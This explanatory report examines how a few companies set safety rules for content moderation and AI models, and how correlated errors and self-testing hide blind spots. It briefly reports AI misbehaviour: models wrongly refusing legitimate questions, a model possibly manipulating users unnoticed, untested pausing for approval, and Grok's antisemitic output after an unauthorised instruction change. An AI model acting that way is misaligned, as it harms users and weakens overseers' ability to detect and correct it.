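# Centralised safety rule-setting in content moderation and AI: blind spots, evidence and alternatives

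## Who writes the safety rules, and what counts as a blind spot?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images and accounts an online service will carry. Companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok write rules on violence, nudity, fraud, terrorism and other subjects, and pay reviewers and build software to apply them. Developers of AI models similarly decide which requests a model should answer, which it should decline, and how it should handle the many in between. In both fields, a handful of private companies make rules for very large and varied populations that have little say in them. This is centralised rule-setting. The worry is that a few people may get something wrong and nobody with the power to correct it will notice or act.

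Rule-setting means deciding what a safety rule contains and how the company will measure compliance with it. Enforcement means applying the rule to a particular post, account or AI response. A platform can spread enforcement over thousands of reviewers in dozens of countries while one policy team decides what they must all look for. When one reviewer misreads a sound rule, others may still read it correctly, but everyone who follows a flawed rule repeats its mistake.

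### From a platform rule to a removed post

Large platforms commonly prohibit users from praising terrorist organisations. The public text of this rule is a few lines in a longer code. Meta's code, called its community standards, is roughly 80 pages long, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025). Carozza and Nossel both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions from outside the company.

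Reviewers have only seconds for each post and need more than a few lines of rules, so the company also writes guidance. The guidance lists the organisations the rule covers, gives examples of wording that counts as praise, and makes exceptions for news reports and condemnation. Much of a rule's meaning comes from this guidance. For example, Meta decided that the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly, "martyr") counted as praise if users applied it to anyone on its list of dangerous people.

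Reviewers cannot read everything, so software does much of the sorting. Engineers train a classifier on posts that reviewers have already labelled, then choose a threshold score above which the platform removes a post automatically. A person may check posts that score just below the threshold. The choice of threshold determines which mistakes the platform will make. Suppose users write ten million posts a day, of which ten thousand praise a terrorist group. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest will remove 9,000 posts correctly and almost 50,000 incorrectly. A higher threshold might cut the wrongful removals to 5,000 but miss 4,000 violations instead of 1,000. Engineering alone cannot settle which is better, so an engineer who picks the threshold is also setting a rule about how much over-enforcement (removing what should stay) to accept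 in exchange for less under-enforcement (leaving up what should go).

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform that removes content to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The European Commission, the EU's executive, collects these statements in a public database. The user can complain to the platform and can also take the dispute to an out-of-court settlement body. Platforms have reversed about 30 per cent of the decisions that users appealed to them.

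An error in the guidance can affect both the classifier and the test of its accuracy. Reviewers label posts by the guidance, the classifier learns from their labels, and the company may then measure the classifier's accuracy against more labels of the same kind. If the guidance treats mourning as praise, a classifier that removes obituaries will score well on that test.

### From an AI rule to a refusal

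The rules for an AI model start with its model specification, the developer's written account of how the model should behave. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that its small set of hard constraints includes a ban on helping anyone build a biological weapon. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, handles such cases by ranking instructions. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), every policy in its specification and every instruction to the model has an authority level, and when two conflict, the one with the higher level applies. Neither the businesses that build on the model nor its users can override the rules against contributing to catastrophic harm. Most other rules are defaults. For example, a user who asks for a mock insult should get one, because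 the policy against abuse ranks below the user's request.

Developers then use these rules to train their models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's graded comparison of nine developers, describes two ways OpenAI does this. Human raters use the Model Spec to judge which of several answers is better, and those judgements become training data. OpenAI also teaches some models to reason over the Spec before answering. Azar reported that Anthropic uses its constitution to produce synthetic training examples and to rank responses.

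Developers test their models before release. OpenAI has published a test suite that tries to cover as many of the assertions in its Model Spec as possible with a small number of representative examples. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* records that the model's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached the company's "high risk" category before safeguards were added. Meta then added several layers of mitigation, measured how reliably the model refused hazardous requests, and released it. At Google, a forum inside its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, approves model releases, according to Google (2026). In each case the company sets the rule and also decides whether its model has met it.

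Once the model is in use, separate classifiers can also scan prompts and answers and block what the model would otherwise have delivered. OpenAI lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the parts of its system that lie outside the Spec. When a request is refused, the user often sees a sentence or two, and a biology teacher with a legitimate question may receive the same refusal as a person with bad intentions.

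Errors are harder to trace in AI models than in human moderation. A moderator can look up the guidance for each post, whereas a model has absorbed its rules through training and may depart from them. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not fully follow the Spec: training lags behind revisions of the text, models sometimes learn the wrong thing in training, no training covers every situation, and a model can give right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. A strange refusal alone therefore does not show whether the rule is bad or the model has misapplied a good one. One of OpenAI's reasons for publishing the Spec is that it lets people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

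Complaint procedures are also less developed. Carozza and Nossel argue that chatbot users need a way to object to harmful or false output, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic publishes the number of appeals it processes alongside its figures on banned accounts. But those appeals are about lost accounts, and a user who wants to challenge a single refusal can do little more than rephrase the question or send feedback.

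### How concentrated rule-setting is

In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99 per cent of their moderation decisions in the EU to enforce their own terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rest were removals of content reported as illegal under EU or national law.

The 99 per cent figure shows that platforms mostly apply their own rules in practice, even in a jurisdiction with an elaborate law on the subject. Legislatures set outer limits and procedures, and companies write nearly all of the working rules. The figure does not show that 99 per cent of removed material was lawful, because company terms overlap with the law. A platform that removes a fraudulent advertisement under its own rules has also removed something illegal, and it has little reason to work through the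 legal question first. Most of the decisions counted may also concern spam and other matters that few people would contest.

Only a few AI developers have published detailed rules for their models. When the Future of Life Institute closed its evidence collection on 3 June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine companies it covered, had a detailed public specification. Meta had promised one, and Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had none. Microsoft, which was not among the nine, published a rulebook in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) write in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

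Some companies may also give their rules to regulators without publishing them. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving the EU's AI Office a model specification. Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code, and xAI has signed its safety and security chapter.

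The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, and the company has asked members of the public where they disagree with the balance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts line by line and found that the red lines had not changed and the ranking of instructions had barely changed. However, OpenAI had moved one principle from the highest authority level down to one that users can override. That principle says a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. The practical effect may be small, but this edit changed how OpenAI intends its models to behave for all of its users.

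Inside OpenAI, the process is fairly broad. Any employee can propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and staff from research, safety, legal, policy and other departments approve the result. Anthropic's constitution, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) published on 21 January, also drew on reviewers outside the company and on several Claude models. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude, though some specialised models do not fully fit it. OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for human readers, while Anthropic writes its constitution mainly for Claude. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that if Anthropic thought the text inaccessible to the public, it should have made a more suitable version for them.

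The length of a developer's usage policy is a poor guide to how much the developer has decided. Carozza and Nossel call AI content policies "paper-thin" and compare Meta's 80 pages of rules for social media with just over three pages for its AI and just over 1,000 words from OpenAI. Those AI policies cover what users may do with the product. OpenAI's Model Spec, which covers how its models should behave, ran to about 28,000 words in the version the Future of Life Institute reviewed.

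### Three forms of centralisation

In the simplest form of centralised rule-setting, one company sets the rules for everyone on its service, as Meta does with its community standards and OpenAI does with its Model Spec. Users have a partial remedy because they can leave for a competitor with different rules, at least where a real competitor exists. Users of AI models can also override many defaults without leaving.

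Leaving helps less when several companies share a component. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) recounts that platforms set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism only after years of Islamic State content. The forum maintains a shared database of hashes, digital fingerprints that let one member recognise terrorist material another has flagged. In AI the shared component is usually the model. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of thirty prominent AI agents, products that carry out tasks for a user, as they stood at the end of 2025. Almost all of those outside China depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini. A firm that builds a travel assistant on Claude, for example, starts with Anthropic's rules and can add its own.

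Companies can also arrive at the same rules without sharing any component. Twelve had published policies on severe risks from advanced AI by December 2025, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes what those policies have in common. Companies can converge on looser rules too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each retreated from earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

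Companies may not have converged on these rules independently. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, so some of the similarity comes from a joint pledge. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, also thinks Anthropic's early policy probably prompted others to publish similar ones. Companies may also agree because a rule is right, so agreement alone is not a sign of error. The danger is that a user who finds the same answer at five companies may mistake it for five separate judgements.

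### What a blind spot is, and how it lasts

A blind spot is a class of cases, not just one, that a rule or its tests handle wrongly without the rule-setter's own checks showing it. For example, a company would have a blind spot if it systematically removed obituaries in one language while its accuracy figures looked good throughout.

The word "wrongly" needs a standard, and people disagree about safety rules for reasons unrelated to anything the rule-setter overlooked. If a company permits gambling advertisements after long debate, some people will reject the choice, but it was deliberate. The least contentious standard is the rule-setter's own stated purpose. A ban on praising terrorists fails that standard if it removes posts mourning their victims. The Oversight Board applies an outside standard, international human rights law. Cases that fail both standards are the strongest evidence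 of blind spots.

Blind spots can have causes other than centralisation. A classifier that handles ten million posts a day will make thousands of errors whoever wrote the rule. Secrecy can hide a fault, too few staff can leave it unexamined, and a company can benefit commercially from it. To blame centralisation, one has to show that the error would have been smaller or surfaced sooner if more people, or more varied people, had written the rule, with volume, staffing and openness unchanged.

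Errors persist for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Some persist because nobody notices them. Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that a user may not realise a model has manipulated them, and that tests can miss failures that appear only in extremely long conversations. Some intended behaviours may have no test at all. Chan observes that OpenAI's report on its coding model GPT-5.3 Codex covered destructive actions on data but did not clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for approval when it should. People cannot complain about errors they don't know exist, so someone has to look for them.

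Other errors are unheard, meaning that the people affected know about them but the rule-setter does not. Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok, writes that early moderation teams often built systems without regard to cultural context, which led to both over-enforcement and under-enforcement. She sees the same weakness in AI testing by technical experts, whose teams lack speakers of many languages and overlook risks that are obvious to people who have lived with them. This is a practitioner's judgement and not a measurement, but the composition of advisory bodies gives it some support. Carozza and Nossel note that when OpenAI set up a mental health council, the company's products were available in over 150 countries, but every council member except one, a Briton, was based in North America.

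Sometimes a rule-setter knows about an error but leaves the rule or test unchanged because a repair would cost money or make another error worse, or because its staff cannot agree. Strictly, such an error is no longer a blind spot, but it belongs in the same inquiry because users suffer the same treatment and outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is unaware of an error or has left it unfixed. Chan gives an example from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In July 2025 an unauthorised change to the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok led, by Chan's account, to frequent antisemitic comments. The risk framework that xAI issued that August described no measures against such changes, so readers cannot tell from it whether the company left the problem unfixed or fixed it without writing that down.

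OpenAI usually writes its Spec to run up to three months ahead of its models, so it may already plan to close some of the gaps it knows about rather than be neglecting them. A single error can also change category over time: at first nobody notices it, then the people it harms recognise it, and later headquarters knows about it but has not corrected it. Classifying a case requires knowing what the company knew and when, and the published rule is seldom enough to establish that. The evidence tends to come from internal documents, whistleblowers or an outside body with the right to ask for it.

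## Why might concentrated rule-setting create errors and keep them hidden?

Any rule-setter will sometimes be wrong. When rule-setting is concentrated, a mistake can spread further and be less likely to be noticed, even if mistakes are no more common.

### A shared error reaches everyone

Suppose ten platforms of equal size each write their own rule on mourning posts, and each has a one-in-ten chance of writing it badly. On average, one platform gets it wrong and a tenth of users lose their obituaries. If one company writes the rule for all ten platforms, the rule has a nine-in-ten chance of harming nobody and a one-in-ten chance of harming everyone. The expected number of people harmed is the same. A central team with more money and experience may well make fewer mistakes than ten small ones, but when it does make one, users can't switch to a platform with a different rule.

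In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) judge how serious such a situation is using an idea from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin. Fishkin uses the term "bottleneck" for a decision that people must get past to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck's severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects, and on whether it is an absolute bar or only a preference. Jain and colleagues had jobs, housing and education in mind, but the idea also fits safety rules. A ban on a platform that most of a country uses is severe because it is absolute and affects many people. A default that an AI user can override with one sentence affects as many people but barely constrains them.

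Errors can also spread between services that look separate. Facebook and Instagram use the same internal guidelines, procedures, infrastructure and moderation staff, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). Someone whose post is removed from one can therefore expect the same treatment on the other. In AI, developers often build safety filters on general-purpose models, sometimes another company's. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists NemotronGuard, which NVIDIA built on Llama 3.1, and WildGuard, which the research institute Ai2 built on a Mistral model. A flaw in the underlying model could pass into the filter, though further training may remove it.

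### No rival rule exists to compare with

People often notice a mistake because someone else does the same job differently. If one platform removes obituaries and another keeps them, a journalist can compare them and ask why. Such comparisons reveal fewer mistakes when error correlation is high, meaning that the two rule-setters are wrong on the same cases more often than expected by chance.

Suppose two rule-setters each miss a share p of harmful cases, and their errors have correlation r. If their errors are independent, r is 0 and both miss the same case with probability p². If r is above 0, the share that both miss rises to p² + r·p(1−p). The share that exactly one of them misses is twice the difference between p and this joint share, or 2(1−r)·p(1−p). With p at 10 per cent, the results are as follows.

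| Error correlation r | Both miss | Exactly one misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Each rule-setter's error rate is 10 per cent in every row, so a company that looks only at its own figures cannot tell which row applies to it. An outsider can see where the two rule-setters disagree without knowing the right answer, but they disagree less often as joint misses become more common. When r reaches 1, the two agree on everything, and their agreement may look like evidence that they are right.

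Disagreement between companies is an imperfect sign of error, even when it is common. Two companies may differ on purpose, and people can notice a disagreement only if they see both decisions on the same case. This is easy with AI models, because anyone can put the same question to several chatbots. It is harder on social media, where people post different things on different platforms and outsiders seldom see what a platform has removed.

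A company can create some of the missing comparison without a competitor. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained language models to detect toxic text and changed only the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a model's starting point. The models were about equally accurate on average, but for roughly 30 per cent of the texts, the decision could change with the seed. Models sometimes disagreed even about texts on which human annotators were unanimous. Gomez and colleagues point out that nobody can discover this by probing a company's one deployed model. The company can, however, discover it by training a second model.

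Comparing competing services does not reveal a mistake they all make. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports an audit of five commercial moderation services using more than five million queries. All five let through too much hate speech that used coded language and named no group. They also flagged too much counter-speech (replies that argue against hatred) and too many slurs reclaimed by the groups they target. A customer who compared the five would have found them broadly alike on these points and had little reason to suspect a problem.

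### The author of the rule also writes its test

Meta's main measure of wrongful removals is precision, the share of removed content that broke its rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how people label each item in a sample of the content Meta has acted on as violating or not "according to our policies". Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. This check catches careless labelling but not a bad policy, because everyone labels by the same guidance.

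Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts average precision at the end of the first half of 2026 at around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram. So about eight or nine of every hundred removals were wrong by Meta's own reading of its rules. That figure excludes removals that correctly applied a mistaken rule.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a 2026 paper by three Meta employees (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison), observes that the people who measure a platform's moderation quality use the same rulebook, training and tools as the system they are measuring. It suggests a check that needs no new sample. Suppose a platform promises an error rate of no more than 3 per cent, removes a million posts, and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. Counted as errors, the reversals alone put the rate at 4.7 per cent or more. The platform has therefore missed its target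 unless it made more than 36 per cent of the reversals for reasons other than error. The check works even if the people who appeal are not representative of everyone whose posts were removed.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the check can miss errors when the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a policy in the same way. The audit then overstates quality and the reviewers reverse too few removals, so neither reveals the problem. The paper also defines "wrong" as inconsistent with the platform's own policy, which leaves out mistakes in the policy itself. It is theoretical and does not apply the method to any real platform.

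A company that designs its own test also chooses the denominator for its error rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), in a passage quoted by Social Media Today, gave the company's first global precision figures, which were above 90 per cent on Facebook and above 87 per cent on Instagram. Meta also wrote that less than 0.1 per cent of all content produced that quarter was removed by mistake. Both statements describe the same errors, but the first divides them by what Meta took down and the second by everything people posted, so the same performance can look like one mistake in ten or one in a thousand.

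The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation but does not define accuracy, as Agarwal and colleagues note. This leaves platforms room to choose their own measure. A platform could define accuracy as the share of decisions that were not overturned on complaint, and could then improve its score by upholding fewer complaints. An outside audit does not necessarily solve this problem. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the auditor concluded that the company had prepared its enforcement metrics fairly according to specified criteria, but warned that other acceptable techniques could give materially different results.

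Automation may make errors harder to detect. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta describes deploying more advanced AI to enforce its rules and using AI to help measure how much violating content remains. If both systems learn from the same labels, they may overlook the same posts.

Self-testing is a problem for small organisations too. A gardening forum may review its own moderators, but its members can see most of what happens there and can start another forum if they dislike it. Centralisation makes self-testing a bigger problem because it leaves fewer outsiders who could run a different test.

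### Local knowledge does not reach the centre

The same word can be a slur, a joke or a term of affection depending on who uses it and to whom. The people who can tell the difference are mostly users, and someone has to tell the policy team what they know.

Moderators are one way for rule-setters to learn about errors, but platforms distribute moderators unevenly across languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the moderator counts that six companies disclosed with independent estimates of how much people post in each language. The smaller platforms leave millions of EU users without any moderators for their national language. Across platforms, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic have far fewer moderators per unit of content than English.

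This is evidence of thin staffing, which is a different fault from centralisation. Centralisation also delays corrections. A moderator who knows that the guidance is wrong about her city's slang must apply it anyway until headquarters agrees to change it, and headquarters has to fit feedback from a hundred countries into one text. A local rule-setter could act on the same knowledge the same day.

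In AI, developers can gather local knowledge as training data. *AfriGuard* (2026) presents human-verified safety data for ten African language varieties and a larger, less thoroughly checked set for more than forty. Its experiments suggest that culturally grounded examples can improve a model's safety with fairly modest additional training, though the results still need repeating with more random seeds. If the results hold up, the models lacked some knowledge that speakers of these languages already had, and supplying it was not especially difficult. A central developer could have collected it too, so its absence may reflect developers' priorities as much as how few of them there are.

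People who understand a community's insults may also share its prejudices, and a distant rule-setter may protect a minority that local rule-setters would ignore. The case for local rule-setters is therefore stronger when they are deciding what words mean than when they are deciding whose speech deserves protection.

### Averages hide small groups

Suppose one language accounts for 0.5 per cent of a platform's moderation decisions, and the platform gets 45 per cent of them wrong, against 5 per cent in other languages. The overall error rate is 0.995 × 5 per cent plus 0.005 × 45 per cent, or 5.2 per cent. Nearly half the decisions in that language are wrong, but this raises the overall rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

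A random sample of 10,000 decisions would contain about 520 errors instead of 500. Chance alone could easily move the total by 40 in either direction, so nobody would notice the extra 20. But about 50 of the sampled decisions would be in the neglected language, with 22 or 23 of them wrong, and anyone who looked at those 50 separately would see the problem. A sample of 1,000 would include only about five such decisions, too few to show much. The platform therefore has to break its figures down by group and deliberately sample more from small groups.

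If speakers of that language had their own platform, its overall error rate would be 45 per cent and its managers could hardly overlook it. Centralisation contributes to the problem by including small groups in a larger total, where their errors have little effect on the overall rate.

The Digital Services Act tries to counter this by requiring very large platforms to report accuracy separately for each official EU language. Trujillo and colleagues examined the first reports that the eight largest social media platforms filed using the EU's standard templates, covering the second half of 2025. Four platforms gave figures by language, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content. Without that information, a platform cannot find errors confined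 to one language.

Even full compliance would leave gaps, because the duty covers only the EU's official languages. Millions of EU residents speak Arabic or Turkish, which are not among them. Small groups can also be defined by profession rather than language. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 AI safety filters in eight domains and found that many did well in some and poorly in others, which a single overall score would hide.

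The choice of statistic, like the choice of group, can hide errors. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation in the EU. Recall is the share of violating posts that the software catches, so the software missed almost half of them. Accuracy could still round to 1.0000 because it also counts correct decisions to leave harmless posts alone, and almost all posts are harmless.

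### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Computer scientists and philosophers have studied a related problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar rules, data or models. Most of the theory is about hiring.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates or use an algorithm that its rival can also use. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two teams of recruiters make independent mistakes. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. However accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would do better to use, whatever its rival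 does. But if both firms use that algorithm, their hires are worse in total than if both had used recruiters.

For example, this can happen when two firms take turns hiring from three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0. Each firm's recruiters put the candidates in the true order half the time and in a random order otherwise. An algorithm produces the true order 53 per cent of the time and a random order otherwise. If both firms use the algorithm, the first hire is worth 1.53 on average and the second 1, a total of 2.53. If both rely on recruiters, the first hire is worth only 1.5 but the second is worth 1.04, a total of 2.54. The second firm does better with its own recruiters because a separate ranking may pick up a strong candidate whom the first firm overlooked. With the algorithm, it takes the second candidate on the same list, even when that list is wrong.

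The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears once the algorithm gives the true order 55 per cent of the time. The theorem also requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either must be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey because each driver sensibly uses it. The theorem shows that better individual decisions can produce a worse overall result, but not that they usually do.

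Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, study how monoculture affects the people being judged. They propose that when decision-makers share components, such as training data or an underlying model, they will fail the same people more often. To measure this, they divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. In the example of two rule-setters who each miss 10 per cent, the value is 5.5 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 1.

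Their experiments support the hypothesis for shared data. Using German loan records and US census records, they trained several models on either the same examples or separate examples from the same source. Models that shared examples generally failed the same individuals more often, though not in every test. Error rates were nearly identical in the two arrangements, so accuracy figures alone would not have revealed the difference. The overlap was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, which means a check for racial bias could miss it.

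Results for shared underlying models were mixed. In tests on photographs, models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models built on a common foundation model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspect that the foundation model's much broader training data kept the models built on it from picking up quirks of a small dataset. Two products with the same underlying model therefore don't necessarily have the same blind spots.

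Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study when several models that must learn from one dataset can avoid failing together. Retraining with a new seed can help when the failures come from randomness in training, but not when the dataset lacks the relevant examples. Suppose a group makes up 0.1 per cent of the population and five companies train on the same 1,000 random examples. The chance that the group is missing altogether is 37 per cent, in which case all five models may fail it while scoring well overall. If each company collects its own 1,000 examples, the chance that the group is missing from all five sets is 0.7 per cent, the same as if one company collected 5,000 examples. For this kind of error, the quantity of independent evidence matters more than the number of rule-setters.

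### The critics' case for a single system

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than much of this literature suggests. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 hiring model.

Hedden and Raghavan mainly dispute the claim that monoculture, in which every firm uses the same algorithm, shuts people out. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will be unemployed whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Under monoculture, a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because the first firm's runner-up becomes the next firm's favourite. Monoculture may therefore change who is unemployed, but not how many. A single biased algorithm could still exclude a whole social group, and ninety algorithms are unlikely to share the same bias. But Hedden and Raghavan argue that people can lose out under many algorithms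 without coming last in any of them, since a candidate whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. Which arrangement is riskier for a group depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. Monoculture is worse if each algorithm is extremely biased against some group, while using many algorithms is worse if none is.

They add that a single system can make bias easier to find and remove. When firms all use the same algorithm, hiring outcomes follow directly from one ranking that investigators can examine. With many algorithms, outcomes depend on how the rankings interact and on the order in which firms hire.

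A single system can contain diversity. An ensemble, for instance, combines the judgements of several algorithms, perhaps by averaging their scores. Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets in which firms could only imperfectly estimate the quality of 1,000 candidates. Firms selected the best candidates when they shared an ensemble of all their estimates, slightly worse ones when each used its own estimate, and worse ones still when they all shared a single ordinary estimate. The ensemble did best because it used all the available information in every decision, while each separate firm used only its own. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that diversity is worth less in practice than the theory implies, because human recruiters share biases and algorithms learn from overlapping data. They accept that an ensemble may be impractical, since someone has to pay for all the separate evaluations.

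### Moderation and refusals have no fixed number of places

The argument about exclusion does not carry over to moderation or AI. A platform has no quota of posts to accept and an AI model has no quota of questions to answer, so one person's rejection does not make room for another. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, candidates would have a better chance of getting a job with many algorithms than with one. They set this case aside because it would mean that diversity created jobs, but moderation classifiers do work by thresholds. They also concede that monoculture would exclude more people from film awards, since every jury could choose the same actor.

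Suppose two chatbots each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of legitimate questions. A user who tries both will go without an answer 1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, and 10 per cent of the time if they make the same errors. The hiring argument does apply where places are scarce. A news feed has a limited number of prominent positions, so when a platform demotes one post, another rises. Human reviewers can also look at only a limited number of cases a day.

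The lack of a quota also supports an argument for monoculture that the hiring debate leaves out, because a single lapse is enough to cause some harms. If two AI models each wrongly answer 10 per cent of dangerous requests and their errors are independent, someone who tries both will succeed 19 per cent of the time. If their errors are identical, the success rate stays at 10 per cent. Diversity therefore helps people with dangerous requests as well as people with legitimate ones, because both need only one system to answer. Which effect matters more depends on the rule. Uniform refusal is clearly attractive for instructions on making a biological weapon, but users lose much more than they gain from uniform treatment of a disputed political insult.

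The hiring theorem does not transfer directly either, because it depends on the first firm taking a candidate out of the pool, whereas a platform that judges a post does not remove it for other platforms. If two platforms both adopt a more accurate classifier, each will make fewer mistakes, but the number of cases that both get wrong can rise. Two independent classifiers that each err 10 per cent of the time are both wrong in 1 per cent of cases. If the platforms instead share one classifier that errs 5 per cent of the time, each platform's error rate halves, but both are wrong in 5 per cent of cases.

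The point about detection applies here in part. With one rulebook, an investigator who finds an error knows where it came from, and a single correction reaches every user, which is easier than chasing the same fault through dozens of companies. But this advantage begins only once someone has found the error, and a single rulebook removes the disagreement that might have prompted someone to look for it. Hedden and Raghavan also describe outcomes that are "directly and transparently tied" to one ranking, and a platform that doesn't publish its guidance or the posts it removes lacks that transparency.

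A company could train several classifiers as an ensemble, or ask several AI models to judge the same request, and send the cases where they disagree to human reviewers. This would expose the kind of arbitrary decisions that Gomez and colleagues found, but not a mistake in the guidance if every classifier learned from labels that followed it. To find such a mistake, the company could still set its rules centrally, but it would need people who interpret them differently and would have to take their disagreement into account.

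Firms that are hiring have a reason to seek such disagreement, because a firm that spots talent its rivals have missed gains a good employee. This incentive is one of the things Hedden and Raghavan expect to limit the damage from monoculture. The incentive is weaker in moderation. A rival could attract users whom a large platform treats badly, but a few thousand speakers of a small language would bring in little advertising revenue, and they would have to leave their friends behind. AI users can switch more easily, so a developer should lose more users by wrongly refusing common requests than by wrongly refusing rare ones.

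Hedden and Raghavan themselves think the most compelling objection to monoculture is perhaps that it can reduce exploration, the trying of options whose value is uncertain. An employer that never hires a certain kind of candidate never learns how well such candidates would do. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, separate groups that did not share information tried more options in total and identified the best one more often than a single group did. Random experiments can make up for reduced exploration, and large online services run many of them.

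Exploration matters more for safety rules than for hiring, where firms have to try different candidates because they cannot all hire the same one. A platform that automatically removes every post of a certain type gets no evidence about whether those posts would have done harm. If another platform allows them, both can learn from what happens. A single rule-setter could get similar evidence by leaving up a small random share of the posts. That might be reasonable for borderline insults but hardly for terrorist recruitment videos, so experiments are least likely to correct mistakes in the strictest rules.

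## Do separate rule-setters and separate models make different mistakes?

A second rule-setter or a second AI model is a useful check on the first only if it gets different cases wrong. Aerospace and railway engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they began to rely on programs that separate teams had written for the same job.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another. A computer runs all the versions at once and acts on the answer most of them give. If the versions fail independently, a majority will rarely fail together. Airbus used two such programs to control the slats and flaps on its A310 airliner. Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

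*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson suspected that people make mistakes on the same parts of a hard problem even when they work alone. They gave one specification to 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million.

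Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Using two universities did not prevent shared faults either, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both.

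Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct on paper but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of 0 degrees between them but forgot that it could also be 180. Knight and Leveson put these faults down to a weak grasp of numerical analysis and geometry. They did not think the specification was to blame for any of the shared faults, which suggests that people can have the same blind spot even when their instructions are sound.

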